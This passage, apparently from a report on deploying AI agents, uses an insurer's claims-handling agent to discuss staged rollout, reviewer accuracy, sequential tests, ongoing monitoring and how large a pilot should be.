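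The researchers assumed, rather than measured, that people would review these cases correctly 90% of the time, and the results depend on that assumption. Sonnet 5 would still qualify under its frozen rule if reviewers were right only 67.7% of the time, but GPT-5.4 would need 80.5% and GPT-5.6-Luna 89.0%. Reviewers can become less attentive over time, so a system with a margin as small as GPT-5.6-Luna's could soon miss its target.

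Reviewers also get the harder cases. Suppose the insurer accepts the agent's decisions on simple claims and has staff decide the rest. If it used the staff's overall success rate of 90.5% for *h*, it would expect 94.6% of all claims to be decided correctly. But staff are right on only 82% of medium and hard claims, so the correct figure is 90.4%, about the same as staff achieve without the agent.

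### Expanding in stages

After these tests, the insurer can let the agent act on a few claims and then extend its permissions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a similar order for AI systems that control networks: tests on held-out scenarios, simulated stress tests, shadow mode, a limited release, and full use only after engineers have tested monitoring and the ability to switch back. The insurer's version might look like this:

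| Stage | What the agent may do | What staff check |
|---|---|---|
| Old claims | Work in a test copy of the system | Every decision |
| Parallel running | Read live files but change nothing | Disagreements, and a sample of the rest |
| Approval | Propose payments on simple claims | Every payment, before it goes out |
| Limited release | Pay up to 20 simple claims a day, at most $1,000 each | Every payment, soon afterwards |
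| Full use | Pay all simple claims up to a higher limit | A random fifth |

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) similarly advises firms to define which decisions need review beforehand, which need it afterwards and which need none. *The Integrator Advantage*, however, lists autonomous payment among the uses a company should avoid. If the insurer followed that advice, it would stay at the approval stage.

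A cap on each payment limits the damage from a single mistake. Limiting the number of claims helps mainly because staff then have time to check payments properly. In the earlier example of the ignored deductible, each wrong payment had a 1% chance of discovery, so the agent made about 100 before anyone noticed. If it handled a tenth as many claims under the same checks, it would still make about 100 wrong payments, but spread over ten times as long. If staff instead recalculated all 20 payments a day and caught half of these errors, the agent would make about two wrong payments before someone noticed.

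Managers will want to look at the results often, and stopping when they look good biases an ordinary test. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) uses confidence sequences to avoid this. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one look at a sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every result, and with 95% probability all of the intervals contain the true value, so the insurer can stop whenever it likes. Each interval is wider than an ordinary one.

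The sequential probability ratio test, invented by Abraham Wald in the 1940s, suits a choice between two possibilities. *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts it to detect whether an agent has become worse after a change. Suppose the insurer wants to distinguish an agent that is right on 95% of claims from one that is right on 89%, with at most about a 5% chance of either mistake. It starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each claim:

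- After a correct decision, it multiplies the score by 0.95/0.89, or 1.07.
- After an error, it multiplies the score by 0.05/0.11, or 0.45.
- It moves to the next stage if the score reaches 19 and withdraws the agent if the score falls to 1/19.

On average, this takes about 120 claims if the agent's rate is 95% and 95 claims if it is 89%. A test of fixed size with the same error rates needs about 210. If the agent is at the break-even rate of 92%, the test is about equally likely to accept or reject it, but either decision costs the insurer little. The test needs prompt, accurate results, so it doesn't help with false payments that an auditor finds months later.

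### Checking after adoption and after changes

The insurer should keep checking randomly chosen claims once the agent is in full use, because staff and customers flag only the errors they suspect. Checking 20 claims a week at $8 each would cost about $8,300 a year. After three months it would have 260 results, enough to notice a fall from 95% to 90% but not one from 95% to 93%. If an AI grader does some checks, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) suggests concentrating human reviews where the grader is least reliable. How well firms do any of this is unclear. In medicine, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine use.

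How much of a trial a firm has to repeat depends on what changed. Under READY, if the target or the estimate of review quality changes, the firm only has to recalculate from the saved results. If the definition of success changes, it can regrade the saved runs, as long as they contain the necessary information. A new model, tool or kind of case requires running the agent again.

Old test claims are useful for judging an update because staff have already worked out the correct decisions, but 200 of them may not be enough. The update in the earlier example, which raises the success rate from 95% to about 97%, would correct about six errors and introduce about two on the 200 pilot claims, a difference that could easily be luck. On 2,000 claims it would correct about 60 and introduce 19, which is clear evidence of an improvement. If engineers keep adjusting the agent to pass the same test claims,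 the insurer needs to replace some of them regularly.

### How large a pilot should be

A larger pilot is worthwhile if it improves the decision by more than it costs. Decision theorists call the expected improvement the *expected value of sample information*. *Value of Information* (2017) explains that planners subtract the cost of the data from this value and typically look for the sample size that makes the difference largest. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) multiplies the improvement per person by the number of people affected by the decision. The same reasoning justifies a larger pilot when an agent will handle more work.

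Suppose an insurer estimates that its agent's success rate is about 92%, the break-even rate, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. Each pilot claim costs $20 to run and check, and the decision whether to adopt the agent covers one year of 50,000 claims. If the insurer could learn the true rate, it would gain about $60,000 on average, because it would adopt the agent only if it was profitable.

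| Claims in the pilot | Value of the better decision | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $37,000 | $1,000 | $36,000 |
| 100 | $44,000 | $2,000 | $42,000 |
| 300 | $53,000 | $6,000 | $47,000 |
| 800 | $57,000 | $16,000 | $41,000 |
| 3,000 | $59,000 | $60,000 | −$1,000 |

The best test size is about 290 claims. An insurer that expects 95%, with the same uncertainty, gains less from testing because few results would change its decision. Its best test size is about 165 claims, for a net gain of roughly $5,000. Neither calculation includes severe failures, which might justify a much larger test or the use of planted cases, which would cost less.

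Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, derive a formula for a firm that tests two options on its customers and then uses the better one for everybody else. The only cost of testing is that some customers get the worse option. The most profitable number of customers for each option is

n = √[(N/4)(s/σ)² + (¾(s/σ)²)²] − ¾(s/σ)²

where *N* is the total number of customers, *s* is the standard deviation of profit from one customer to the next, and σ is the standard deviation of the firm's beliefs about each option's average profit. For two vendors' agents, the insurer might have *s* = $30 and σ = $3. It should then test each agent on about 1,050 claims if it has 50,000 in total, and on about 290 if it has 5,000.

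A conventional test with an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in success rates would need about 14,000 claims for each agent. Feit and Berman explain that such tests are too conservative for choosing between two options. If the options are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one does little harm, and if they differ a lot, a small test will usually reveal the difference. Their formula for the best test size leaves out the cost of checking results. Including it would make the best size even smaller.

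### When testing costs more than it is worth

Testing takes time, and each month of delay costs the insurer that expects 95% about $12,500. A pilot with a net value of $5,000 would not justify even a two-week delay. The results may also soon be out of date. Claude Fable 5.2 followed Fable 5.1 within three months, so a six-month trial could end with precise figures for a model that has already been replaced.

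*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models the choice between deploying AI now, running a pilot and waiting while the technology improves. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, assumes that a pilot teaches a firm how to use AI and that full deployment has a cost the firm can't recover. In the model, surplus depends on the firm's skill multiplied by the quality of the available AI, and a pilot is better than waiting if the skill it builds is worth more than the pilot costs.

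Suppose a firm would earn $100,000 a year from today's AI, and deployment costs $150,000. Next year's AI is equally likely to be no better or three times as good.

- If the firm waits and deploys only if AI improves, it expects to gain $75,000.
- If a $10,000 pilot raises its skill by 20%, it expects to gain $95,000.
- If it deploys now and its system captures a tenth of any improvement, it expects to gain $60,000. If the system captures three quarters, the figure is $125,000.

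Deploying now is best here if the system captures at least 45% of any improvement. Rapid progress is therefore a reason to build systems whose model the firm can replace cheaply. Part of a pilot's value also outlasts the model it tested. The insurer can reuse its marked claims, its definition of a correct decision and its list of planted forgeries to test the next model within days.

A firm can also adopt an AI agent first and test it in operation, if it can reverse the decision. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* (2021) describes this choice for new medical treatments. When more data are worth collecting, regulators can approve a treatment while research continues if they can reverse the approval; otherwise, they should wait for the data.

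The same reasoning applies to each of the agent's permissions. If the agent sorts incoming claims or drafts letters that staff approve, the insurer can correct mistakes and switch it off the same day, so a long trial would mostly delay the benefits. The insurer can't easily recover a large payment to a fraudster or restore deleted records, so it should grant those permissions only after the forgery and fault tests. Dismissing the claims handlers would also make adoption hard to reverse, because nobody would be left to take the work back.
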